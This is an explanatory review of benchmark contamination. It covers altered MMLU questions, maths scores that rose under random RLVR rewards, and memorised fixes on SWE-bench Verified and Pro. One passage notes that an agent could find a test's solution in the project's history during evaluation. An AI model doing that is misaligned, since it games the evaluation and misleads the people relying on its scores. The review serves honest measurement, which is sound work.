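The researchers, from UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, tested 16 models on two sets of questions in English and Spanish. One was MMLU, which has been public for years, and the other was a private collection of university entrance exams that nobody had put online. *None of the Others* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the details. The table shows percent accuracy on the English questions for some of the models, with the average for all 16.

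| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Private exams, original | Private exams, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78 | 30 | 75 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |
| Average of 16 | 66 | 30 | 69 | 36 |

In the study, the alteration cut accuracy by between 10% and 93% of the original score, depending on the model and the question set. The smallest drop was DeepSeek-R1-70B's on the private exams in English, from 60% to 54%. That drop probably understates the effect of the alteration, because the same model scored 77% on the original Spanish version of those questions, so something other than a lack of knowledge had already lowered its English score.

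Before any alteration, the models did slightly better on the private exams than on MMLU, the opposite of what one would expect if they had depended on having seen the test. Yet their scores fell sharply when the correct option was removed, as though they had depended on memory. Both results can be true, because the first compares scores on two different tests and the second compares scores on original and altered questions.

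The two sets differ in difficulty as well as exposure, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure exposure alone. MMLU includes professional-level questions, while the private questions are for people entering university. Some of the private questions also have only three options, which makes guessing easier. If the private exams were 6 points easier for the models and exposure added 3 points to their MMLU scores, the models would score 3 points higher on the private exams even though their MMLU scores were inflated. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than exposure in this comparison.

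This test compares each set of questions with its own altered version, so a difference in difficulty between the sets matters less. The average relative drop in accuracy was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exams, each in its original language. The 7-point difference might reflect exposure to MMLU, though the drops are closer in percentage points of accuracy, at about 36 and 31. The large drop on the private exams must have a cause other than memorisation, since those questions were never public.

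One candidate is ordinary knowledge. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reproducing text that a model has seen from other kinds of correct recall. A model that picks Canberra as the capital of Australia has recalled a fact, which it can do without having seen the exam question. If the options are changed to Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers", the model may choose Sydney even though it can still recall the capital. Most exams are meant to test this kind of knowledge, so the ability to recall it is not an artefact.

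The new option itself may also confuse models. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9% on the altered MMLU, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it must have avoided the new option, perhaps because "none of the above" is seldom the right answer in the exams it learned from. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026), which compares 27 models with and without answer options, finds that models trained to reason are especially good at using the options to work out an answer. Removing the correct option takes away those clues as well as any memorised answer.

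Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the largest drops as a sign that models answer from memory and don't truly reason. But a low score could come from weak reasoning, from a tendency to avoid the new option, or from both. The results are better evidence that the high-scoring models weren't just recalling answers, since memorised answers can't explain o3-mini's 77% on altered questions from a private exam.

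As a control to help separate these explanations, researchers could replace one of the wrong options with the same phrase and keep the correct answer. If accuracy also fell in the control, the wording would be at least part of the cause. Human scores on the altered questions would show how much harder they are for someone who knows the subject. Sánchez Salido and colleagues list that comparison as future work.

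## Case study: maths scores that rose under random rewards

In 2025 a maths model's benchmark score rose by more than 20 points after training that gave it no information about which answers were right. Researchers offered several explanations, including contamination, and ran experiments to decide between them.

The training method was reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question, each answer gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is

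A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four answers are correct, the average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1.

### Rewards from a coin toss

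In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers by the equivalent of a coin toss instead of checking whether they were correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500. Accuracy started at 49.4% and rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Rewarding only answers that matched a particular wrong answer added 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some lost accuracy.

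Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the randomly rewarded answers were correct, most of the penalised answers would have been correct too. The two effects cancel out on average, so rewarding mostly correct answers does not explain why random rewards helped.

The paper's explanation is that training with random rewards made the model use a method it had already learned, writing Python code in its answers, more often. Before this training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. After the training, as many as 95.6% of answers contained code.

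Prompting alone had a similar effect. When the researchers made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

The shift to code can't fully explain the gain. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracies, using code in 95.6% of answers would have raised the score to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly half the observed gain. Rewarding wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score just as much when answers containing Python received no reward.

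It is also unclear how random rewards could amplify anything. Shao and colleagues suggest clipping, which limits how far training can move a probability in one round. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token at 0.9 would be allowed to rise to 1.08, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit never restrains its rise. Training may therefore drift towards what the model already tends to write.

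Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs on the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping, though some of their runs improved by chance.

Results on a newer test hinted at contamination. On the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after the models' training cutoffs, the substitutes for correct rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But each test has only 30 problems, so a few lucky answers could explain much of the difference.

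### The contamination account

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for the gains. Either Qwen had seen the test problems, or it was good enough at maths to benefit even from noisy training. To test for exposure, they gave each model the first 60% of every problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. The table gives the results in percent.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
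|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when the last 40% of each problem's text was missing, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench problems, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%. It is hard to see how Qwen could complete so many old problems and no new ones unless its training data contained the old ones.

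To find out whether exposure explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues needed problems that no model had seen. They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Many of the answers are long decimals that a model will rarely get exactly right, so they gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

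r = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

An answer of 200.4 when the correct one is 200 therefore earns about 0.8.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, once with 5-step and once with 10-step expressions. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains at most, and rewards that favoured wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that the model's mathematical strength can't explain the MATH-500 result, because it should have helped on the new problems too.

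The completion test is strong evidence of exposure, but the comparison with RandomCalculation is weaker evidence. RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in difficulty and subject as well as exposure. The untrained model could solve most of MATH-500 but almost never got RandomCalculation's long calculations exactly right. If random rewards only make a model do more reliably what it can already do, they would barely improve its score on these calculations even if nothing had leaked.

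Memorised answers can't fully explain the scores on the older tests. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in problems from common benchmarks. When they put the problems in a different story, the model stopped writing code, which suggests that it had been trained on similar worked solutions.

### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain has a much simpler explanation, which is that the official chat format, or template, lowers the scores of Qwen models that haven't been trained for conversation. Wu and colleagues found that the template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 50.6%. The version trained for conversation scored 83.6% without the template and 82.2% with it.

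The next table compares these baselines with the results of Shao and colleagues. Their default prompt gave a starting score close to the baseline measured with the template.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500, % |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 49.4 |
| Untrained, answer begins with Python | 64.4 |
| Untrained, no template | 72.2 |
| After training with random rewards | 70.8 |
| After training with wrong answers rewarded | 73.5 |
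| After training with correct rewards | 78.5 |

Removing the template raised the untrained model's score to about the level reached by 300 steps of training with random rewards. The gain from training with correct rewards, measured against the untrained model, fell from 29.1 points in the original comparison to 6.3, just outside the margin of error of about 5 points. The figures come from two research groups with somewhat different set-ups, so a gap of a point or two means little.

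Shao and colleagues found that using unrelated filler text as the prompt could improve the untrained model's results. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points compared with the default prompt.

The template seems to have interfered with answering in general, although Wu and colleagues take the recovery from it as a sign that the model was recalling answers. In their detailed results, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, the template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 68.5% to 48.8% on MATH-500 and from 9.5% to 5.8% on LiveMathBench, where the model had no answers to recall. The relative loss was at least as large on the new problems. Training probably repaired much of the damage, which would explain why the MATH-500 score rose from 49% to 71%, but not how much of the 71% came from having seen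 the problems before.

### Random rewards on clean problems

If the effect required contamination, random rewards should never help on problems a model has not seen. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this on logic tasks. The first author, Haoze Wu, is not the Wu who led the contamination study. The most informative result comes from KOR-Bench, a benchmark meant to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. Its Operation subset defines new mathematical operators for the model to apply.

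Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of the maths model, scored 27.2% on the Operation subset of KOR-Bench. After training on a different collection of puzzles, it scored 53.6% with random rewards and 82.4% with correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved, from 60.4% to 69.2% with random rewards and 76.0% with correct ones. Neither model completed any Operation question from partial text, even when given 80% of it. On three other KOR-Bench subsets, where Qwen had scored below 10%, random rewards made almost no difference, but correct ones helped.

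Haoze Wu and colleagues conclude that what matters is how proficient the model already is at the task. They measure this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model that gets 4 of 16 answers right has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@8 of 96%. Such a model often finds the right answer but doesn't settle on it, so training that merely makes its output more consistent could raise its score a good deal.

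The same paper's voting results support this reading. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the untrained Qwen model gave 46.0% on Operation, only 7.6 points below the score with random rewards. Rewarding the model just for using the right format brought its score to 37.2%, so formatting probably also accounts for some of the gain.

Proficiency does not predict the results perfectly. Qwen2.5-7B began with 45.2% on BBH, a broad set of reasoning tasks, well above its score on Operation. The paper still classifies BBH as a poor match for the model, and random rewards lowered its BBH score to 32.7%.

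#### What the completion test can miss

The claim that Operation was clean rests on the completion test. Like many other probes, this test can miss reworded problems and exposure that later training has hidden. For example, Wu and colleagues report that when given 60% of the text, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32% of the MATH-500 problems, but the finished model built from it completed only 5.8%.

The test can also give false positives when the missing part is short. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which it could not have seen. Competition problems often end in stock phrases that a model can guess.

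For Operation, release dates are better evidence than the completion test. KOR-Bench appeared in October 2024, after both models were released, so their training data was unlikely to contain exact copies. The models may still have been trained on similar exercises.

#### Whether the accounts conflict

The two accounts conflict only in their strongest forms. Wu and colleagues write that "once leakage is removed, spurious gains evaporate", and the Operation result contradicts this. But that result doesn't show whether Qwen's MATH-500 scores are inflated, because Operation is a different test. Contamination can also make a model proficient at a benchmark. Pass@k doesn't distinguish memory from skill, so a model that has memorised half the answers will have a high pass@k, and random rewards may help it produce those answers more often.

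Results on RandomCalculation can't show which account is right either, because we would expect random rewards to fail there under both. A better experiment would use new problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested random rewards on generated arithmetic word problems, using checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from many points in its original training. At the end of pretraining, the model's accuracy was 2.5%. Training with random rewards raised it by an average of 4.3 points, and training with correct rewards raised it by 79.5. After a small amount of further training on selected, task-focused data, the model's accuracy was 13.5% before any rewards, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight random-reward runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, while the rest gained much less or nothing.

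The effect was erratic across twelve points in this later stage, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding +10 at only three. The selected data may also have included similar exercises, but the test problems were new, so the large gains can't have come from leaked answers.

Mao and colleagues then replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. Since the training data contained no problems to learn from, the successful runs must have improved by using skills the model already had. Mao and colleagues allow that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

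Chen and colleagues also argue that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. In a run without clipping, a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's output improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training broke down. However, both the original Llama model and the reasoning model showed contamination on MATH-500, so this run doesn't rule out contamination as the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause of such gains as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

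### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the matter by comparing the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards, meaning rewards unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. The model processes text through a series of 28 layers. They argue that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that the layers from 21 onwards adapt to the signal.

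They tested this with several interventions:

- They copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, a layer at a time. Accuracy recovered well up to layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21.
- They reset part of layers 18 to 20 to the weights from before training. On MATH-500 questions they call leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. Resetting layers 21 and 22 cost 6 points.
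- They strengthened or weakened ten neurons in layer 18, which moved accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by about 4 points in either direction.
- They built a detector that weakens a set of neurons in layer 19 only when a question looks memorised. It acted on 79 of 128 leaked questions and turned 19 correct answers into wrong ones. It never acted on 30 problems from AIME 2025 or 100 from LiveMathBench.

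These results show that the chosen layers contribute to the trained model's new successes. The evidence that those successes come from memory depends on how Yan and colleagues identified leaked questions, which they defined as those the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model could also move from wrong to right by recovering from a bad template, writing more code or reasoning better. Yan and colleagues attribute the small gains on LiveMathBench to formatting and existing abilities.

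The definition also makes some of the findings unsurprising. Restoring old weights should lower accuracy most on questions that only the trained model got right, and very little on questions that both versions got right. Yan and colleagues found this pattern. They interpret it as a sign that memorisation and reasoning rely on different parts of the model, but it could appear even if nothing had leaked.

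The sorting of questions was also noisy. By definition, the untrained model had got the leaked MATH-500 questions wrong, yet it scored 78% on them in the weight experiments. Its answers must have varied a great deal between attempts or test conditions, so some of the changes from wrong to right were probably luck.

Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as contaminated, partly because its scores moved so much under spurious rewards. But Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only about one of the 272 MinervaMath problems. Resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on the MinervaMath questions treated as leaked by 16 points, more than on MATH-500. If MinervaMath was clean, these layers do something other than recall test answers.

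Another of their findings fits memorisation better. As training with wrong rewards continued, Qwen found the correct answers to MATH-500 questions more predictable but the full text less predictable. For Llama, both became less predictable. A stronger test would first identify leaked questions independently, for instance by checking whether the model could complete their text before this training. It would then check whether the same interventions harm performance on those questions more than on others of equal difficulty.

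### Controls for training gains

Shao and colleagues wrote in their revised abstract of February 2026 that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". That is reasonable if capability means a new skill. But the model did become better under the default prompt at using skills it already had, which can matter to someone who has to use that prompt.

Researchers who claim that training improved a model's reasoning need to compare its score with the best score the model could reach before that training under fair prompting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat ordinary prompting with a few worked examples or a request for reasoning, which requires no training. Researchers should choose the prompt on separate problems, because trying many prompts on the test itself would inflate the baseline.

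The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 recommends a random-reward run as a further control. Such a run has the same questions, format and number of steps as the real one, and lacks only the information about which answers are right. Subtracting its score shows what that information added, but random rewards sometimes do harm. They lowered Llama's MATH-500 score from 32.5% to 26.8% in *Mirage or Method?*, while correct rewards raised it to 38.6%. Subtracting the random run would put the gain at 11.8 points, although the model improved by only 6.1. It is safer to compare with whichever is higher, the random run or the best untrained score:

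added by correct rewards = S_correct − max(S_random, S_untrained).

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, subtracting the random-reward score from the correct-reward score gives 78.5 − 72.2 = 6.3 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on Operation, where the best untrained score was 46.0%, from voting, the difference is 82.4 − 53.6 = 28.8 points. Correct rewards clearly contributed something on Operation that random rewards could not. Because random-reward runs vary so much, the comparison should use the average of several runs, not the best or the first.

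The test problems should also be absent from the model's pretraining data, and the model should be able to solve some of them before reinforcement learning. MATH-500 doesn't meet the first condition for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the longer RandomCalculation problems barely meet the second.

The training method should work on more than one family of models. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers, one of which trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often didn't improve others. If a method works on Qwen but fails on Llama, its success depends on something in the model it starts from. This doesn't prove that the gain on Qwen came from contamination, since Llama may lack the skill that training brought out in Qwen.

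## Case study: coding agents and SWE-bench Verified

There are many correct ways to fix a bug, so coding benchmarks tend to run tests on a model's code instead of comparing it with a reference solution. If the tests require a detail that the task never mentioned, correct fixes without that detail will fail, and a model that has memorised the original fix will have an advantage.

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature that the project has since dealt with. The benchmark works like this:

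1. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix.
2. It edits the code and submits its changes.
3. The benchmark runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set passed before the fix and should still pass.
4. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

The hidden tests come from the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved the issue. The human-written fix in that pull request is called the gold patch.

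Some of the original problems were unfair, so OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of them, three engineers to a problem. OpenAI released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the set became a standard part of model announcements. Brand and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, call it one of the best public tests of coding agents. They also note that it consists mainly of simple bug fixes in familiar projects, and rate its contamination risk as high.

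### OpenAI's audit of the hard problems

In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

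In about 49 of the 82, a fix passes the tests only if it is written in a particular way. One issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to take account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails before any test can run.

In another 26 or so, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't mention. For example, a pull request to the maths library SymPy fixed three faults in the function `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault they were told about and failed because of the other two.

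The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 didn't solve consistently, so it doesn't mean that most of the benchmark is flawed. The other 362 may have faults too, but o3 solved them consistently, so those faults can't have been much of an obstacle.

### Getting models to recite the fixes

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

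GPT-5.2's training data evidently included information about a later version of Django than the one the model was editing. That information could have come from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark. The effect on the score is the same either way, but removing every SWE-bench file from the training data would leave the release notes in.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark. The three were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The procedure had four steps:

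1. GPT-5 received the problem's ID, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried to get the other model to reveal details of the problem. It could change its questions, the model's general instructions or the opening words of the model's reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information specific to the problem had come out, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
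4. In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

All three models reproduced a gold patch or exact details of a problem description in at least some cases. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strong examples they published, but the examples are not equally convincing.

The clearest evidence of memorization comes from Gemini 3 Flash. Given only the ID of a Django problem about usernames that end in a line break, it reproduced the problem description and the whole patch, including the new regular expression and the line numbers. It could hardly have done this without having seen the fix.

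Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the project's public code before the fix, and any model attempting the problem would see them. The example shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy. It is weaker evidence that Claude knew the solution, because the question already included the fact that the fix stopped the relevant behaviour.

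GPT-5.2 received a hint that a Django login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It responded with the condition `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI describes this response as the exact gold patch. The condition is the same, but GPT-5.2 put it at the start of the function, while the gold patch has it after a step that looks for the username elsewhere. A good programmer could have guessed much of this from the hint, though perhaps not the password check.

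OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems each model could recite, so the audit establishes exposure but doesn't measure its extent. A useful control would be to repeat the questioning with issues resolved after a model's training cutoff. Any apparent recall of those issues would have to come from guesswork or from hints in GPT-5's questions.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* describes a simpler test that needs no questioner. Models had to name the file containing a bug from the text of the issue alone, without seeing the project's list of files. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. Some of the gap may come from general familiarity with popular projects, since a model can know how Django arranges its files without remembering any particular fix.

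### How the two faults combine

A strong coding model already solves most fair problems, so memorizing the fixes adds little. Memorization makes a large difference when the tests require a name that the problem statement doesn't give, because few models will pass those tests without having seen the fix.

Suppose a model was exposed to 30% of the fixes. On the 418 problems that the audit did not find to be flawed, it solves 95% without exposure to the fix and 100% with it. On the 82 flawed problems, it solves 10% without exposure and 90% with it. Exposure then adds about 6 solved problems among the 418 and about 20 among the 82. These invented rates show how three quarters of the inflation could come from a sixth of the benchmark.

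The total gain in this example is 26 problems, or 5.2 points, nearly as much as the best score rose in the six months before the audit. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much models had seen of it in training, and stopped reporting scores on it. It also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but published no figures for this effect.

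Removing the flawed problems would not have repaired the benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset. A cleaner version of SWE-bench Verified would have 418 problems, but o3 consistently solved 362 of them. Only 56 would be difficult and apparently fair, and a score of 50% on those would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

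### Scores above the ceiling

If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for its Claude Mythos Preview model, averaged over five attempts. Even if the model solved all 418 other problems, it must have passed about 51 of the 82 flawed ones, or 63%. Claude Opus 5 later scored 96.0%, which requires passing at least 62 of the 82.

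Recall is an obvious explanation, but the ceiling was probably less firm than this arithmetic suggests. OpenAI chose problems that o3 did not solve *consistently*, so o3 may have solved some of the 82 some of the time. OpenAI also describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a better model might pass those that are only extremely difficult.

A model may also correctly guess a project's conventions. The pyreverse tests import `get_annotation` together with `get_visibility`, so a programmer who named new functions in the same style might guess the right name. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of another benchmark, acknowledges that nearby code can often resolve an ambiguity in the instructions. Other flawed problems may reward thoroughness. Someone who looked for related bugs in `nthroot_mod` could find and fix all three.

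The name `edit_only` would be much harder to guess. Researchers could measure how often guessing works by giving the flawed problems to experienced engineers who don't know the later versions of the projects. If the engineers passed 60% of them, a score of 93.9% would need no special explanation, but if they passed only 5%, recall would be much more likely.

An agent can also find the fix during the test. A project's files often include its full history, which may contain the solution. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

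### Anthropic's memorisation filter

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanies the model, Anthropic acknowledges signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to remember the gold patch at the end and reproduced its exact helper functions. Anthropic argues that memorisation nevertheless doesn't explain the model's improvement over earlier ones. Its check went as follows:

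1. A Claude model compared every submitted patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was memorised. It looked for signs such as copied comments, and had instructions to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
2. A separate rule flagged patches that copied long stretches of comments from the gold patch.
3. If any attempt by any of the models looked memorised, the problem was removed for all of them.
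4. Anthropic rescored the models on the remaining problems and repeated this for every probability threshold.

Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at every threshold. At 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points.

On SWE-bench Verified, the lead before filtering was 13.1 points, or about 66 problems. If removing up to 75 problems reduced the lead by no more than 3.5 points, the removed problems contributed at most about 25 of those 66. Memorisation that the judge detected therefore doesn't account for most of the lead.

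This argument concerns the difference between two models and doesn't show that 93.9% accurately measures coding skill. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview's own score hardly changed as the filter became stricter, but this would happen even if the model had memorised every removed problem. Removing 60 solved problems from the benchmark would lower its score only from 93.9% to 93.1%. In the graph's caption, Anthropic accepts that the model may have memorised some of the harder flagged problems, which the older models couldn't solve.

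It would also help to know how many of OpenAI's 82 problems the filter removed. If it removed most of them, a score near 94% on the remaining benchmark problems would no longer exceed any ceiling.

Anthropic used a more direct method for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It rewrote questions or altered images to change the right answer, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a graph instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the 100 altered items than on the originals, even though most of the original questions and answers were in Anthropic's training data. This method would take much more work for SWE-bench, because an altered coding problem would need different code and new tests.

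### A simulated objection

A short program in *anthropic-error*, by the GitHub user kmdupr33, is meant to show that a model could produce a similar graph by cheating. It simulates two models on 500 made-up problems. The weaker model solves about 80% of the problems. The stronger one solves the same problems plus half of the rest, and the program gives each of these extra solutions a higher memorisation score, as if the model had recalled them all.

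The simulated lead is 10 points without a filter. Going by the program's settings, it stays at about 9 points however strict the filter is. A reader of the graph would conclude that memorisation made little difference, even though the program made every extra solution look more memorised.

But the simulation doesn't reproduce Anthropic's test, because it filters each model by its own memorisation scores, whereas Anthropic scored every model on the same set of problems. When a solution that only the stronger model found is flagged as possibly memorised, the simulation removes the problem from that model's total but can still count it as a failure for the weaker model. Using the same problems for both models would reduce the simulated 10-point lead to about 4.5 points at a threshold of 0.7 and to under 3 at 0.5.

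A simpler objection, and a harder one to answer, is that the judge may not have detected memorisation well. If its scores had nothing to do with memorisation, the filter would remove problems at random, and the lead would stay about the same at every threshold. The lead could also stay about the same if it were genuine and the judge were excellent. It did shrink a little, so the judge was probably detecting something, but Anthropic doesn't report how much memorisation it missed.

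Suppose Mythos Preview's whole lead came from recall and the judge flagged 30% of the recalled solutions at a threshold of 0.7. The filter would then remove about 20 of the 66 extra problems, which is consistent with what Anthropic found. The lead also survived much stricter thresholds, so recall is unlikely to explain all of it, but it could explain part.

The judge looked for copied code and comments, so it was especially likely to miss the kind of recall that matters most on flawed problems. In the `edit_only` case, a model could remember only the parameter's name and write everything else itself.

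To settle the question, Anthropic would need to test the judge on patches whose origin is known. Researchers could train a model on the gold patches for half the problems and count how many of its recalled solutions the judge flags. They could also measure false alarms on patches by engineers who had never seen the fixes. Some test cases should involve a model that remembers only a name or an idea from the gold patch. If the judge flagged 80% of recalled solutions at the 0.7 threshold, recall could explain at most about 31 of the 66 extra problems (25 ÷ 0.8).

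Results on other benchmarks also suggest that much of the improvement was real. Anthropic reports gains on internal coding tests that were not in any training data. An outside analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, estimates that the model was a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. The larger lead on SWE-bench Pro could come from a particular strength in coding, exposure to its problems in training, or both.

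### What later system cards reported

Anthropic's later reports contain less about memorisation. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gave scores of 95% and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. For memorisation, it referred readers to the Mythos Preview card and included no new graph. The earlier result doesn't necessarily apply to the newer models, because they wrote different patches and may have had different training data.

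The SWE-bench section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the 96.0% score without mentioning a memorisation check. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 dropped SWE-bench Verified but reported 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro. The section reporting that score doesn't mention a check either.

Anthropic's description of SWE-bench Pro also changed. The Mythos Preview card describes it as having "no public ground-truth leakage", but also reports signs of memorisation on it. The June and July cards refer to "reduced" leakage, and the September card leaves the phrase out.

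### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose problems involve larger changes across several files. OpenAI had questioned models to check for contamination and found fewer and milder cases with SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

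OpenAI had checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination before recommending it, but audited the tests only afterwards. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to each project's code investigated these, and a researcher then labelled 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Engineers separately reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and counted 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

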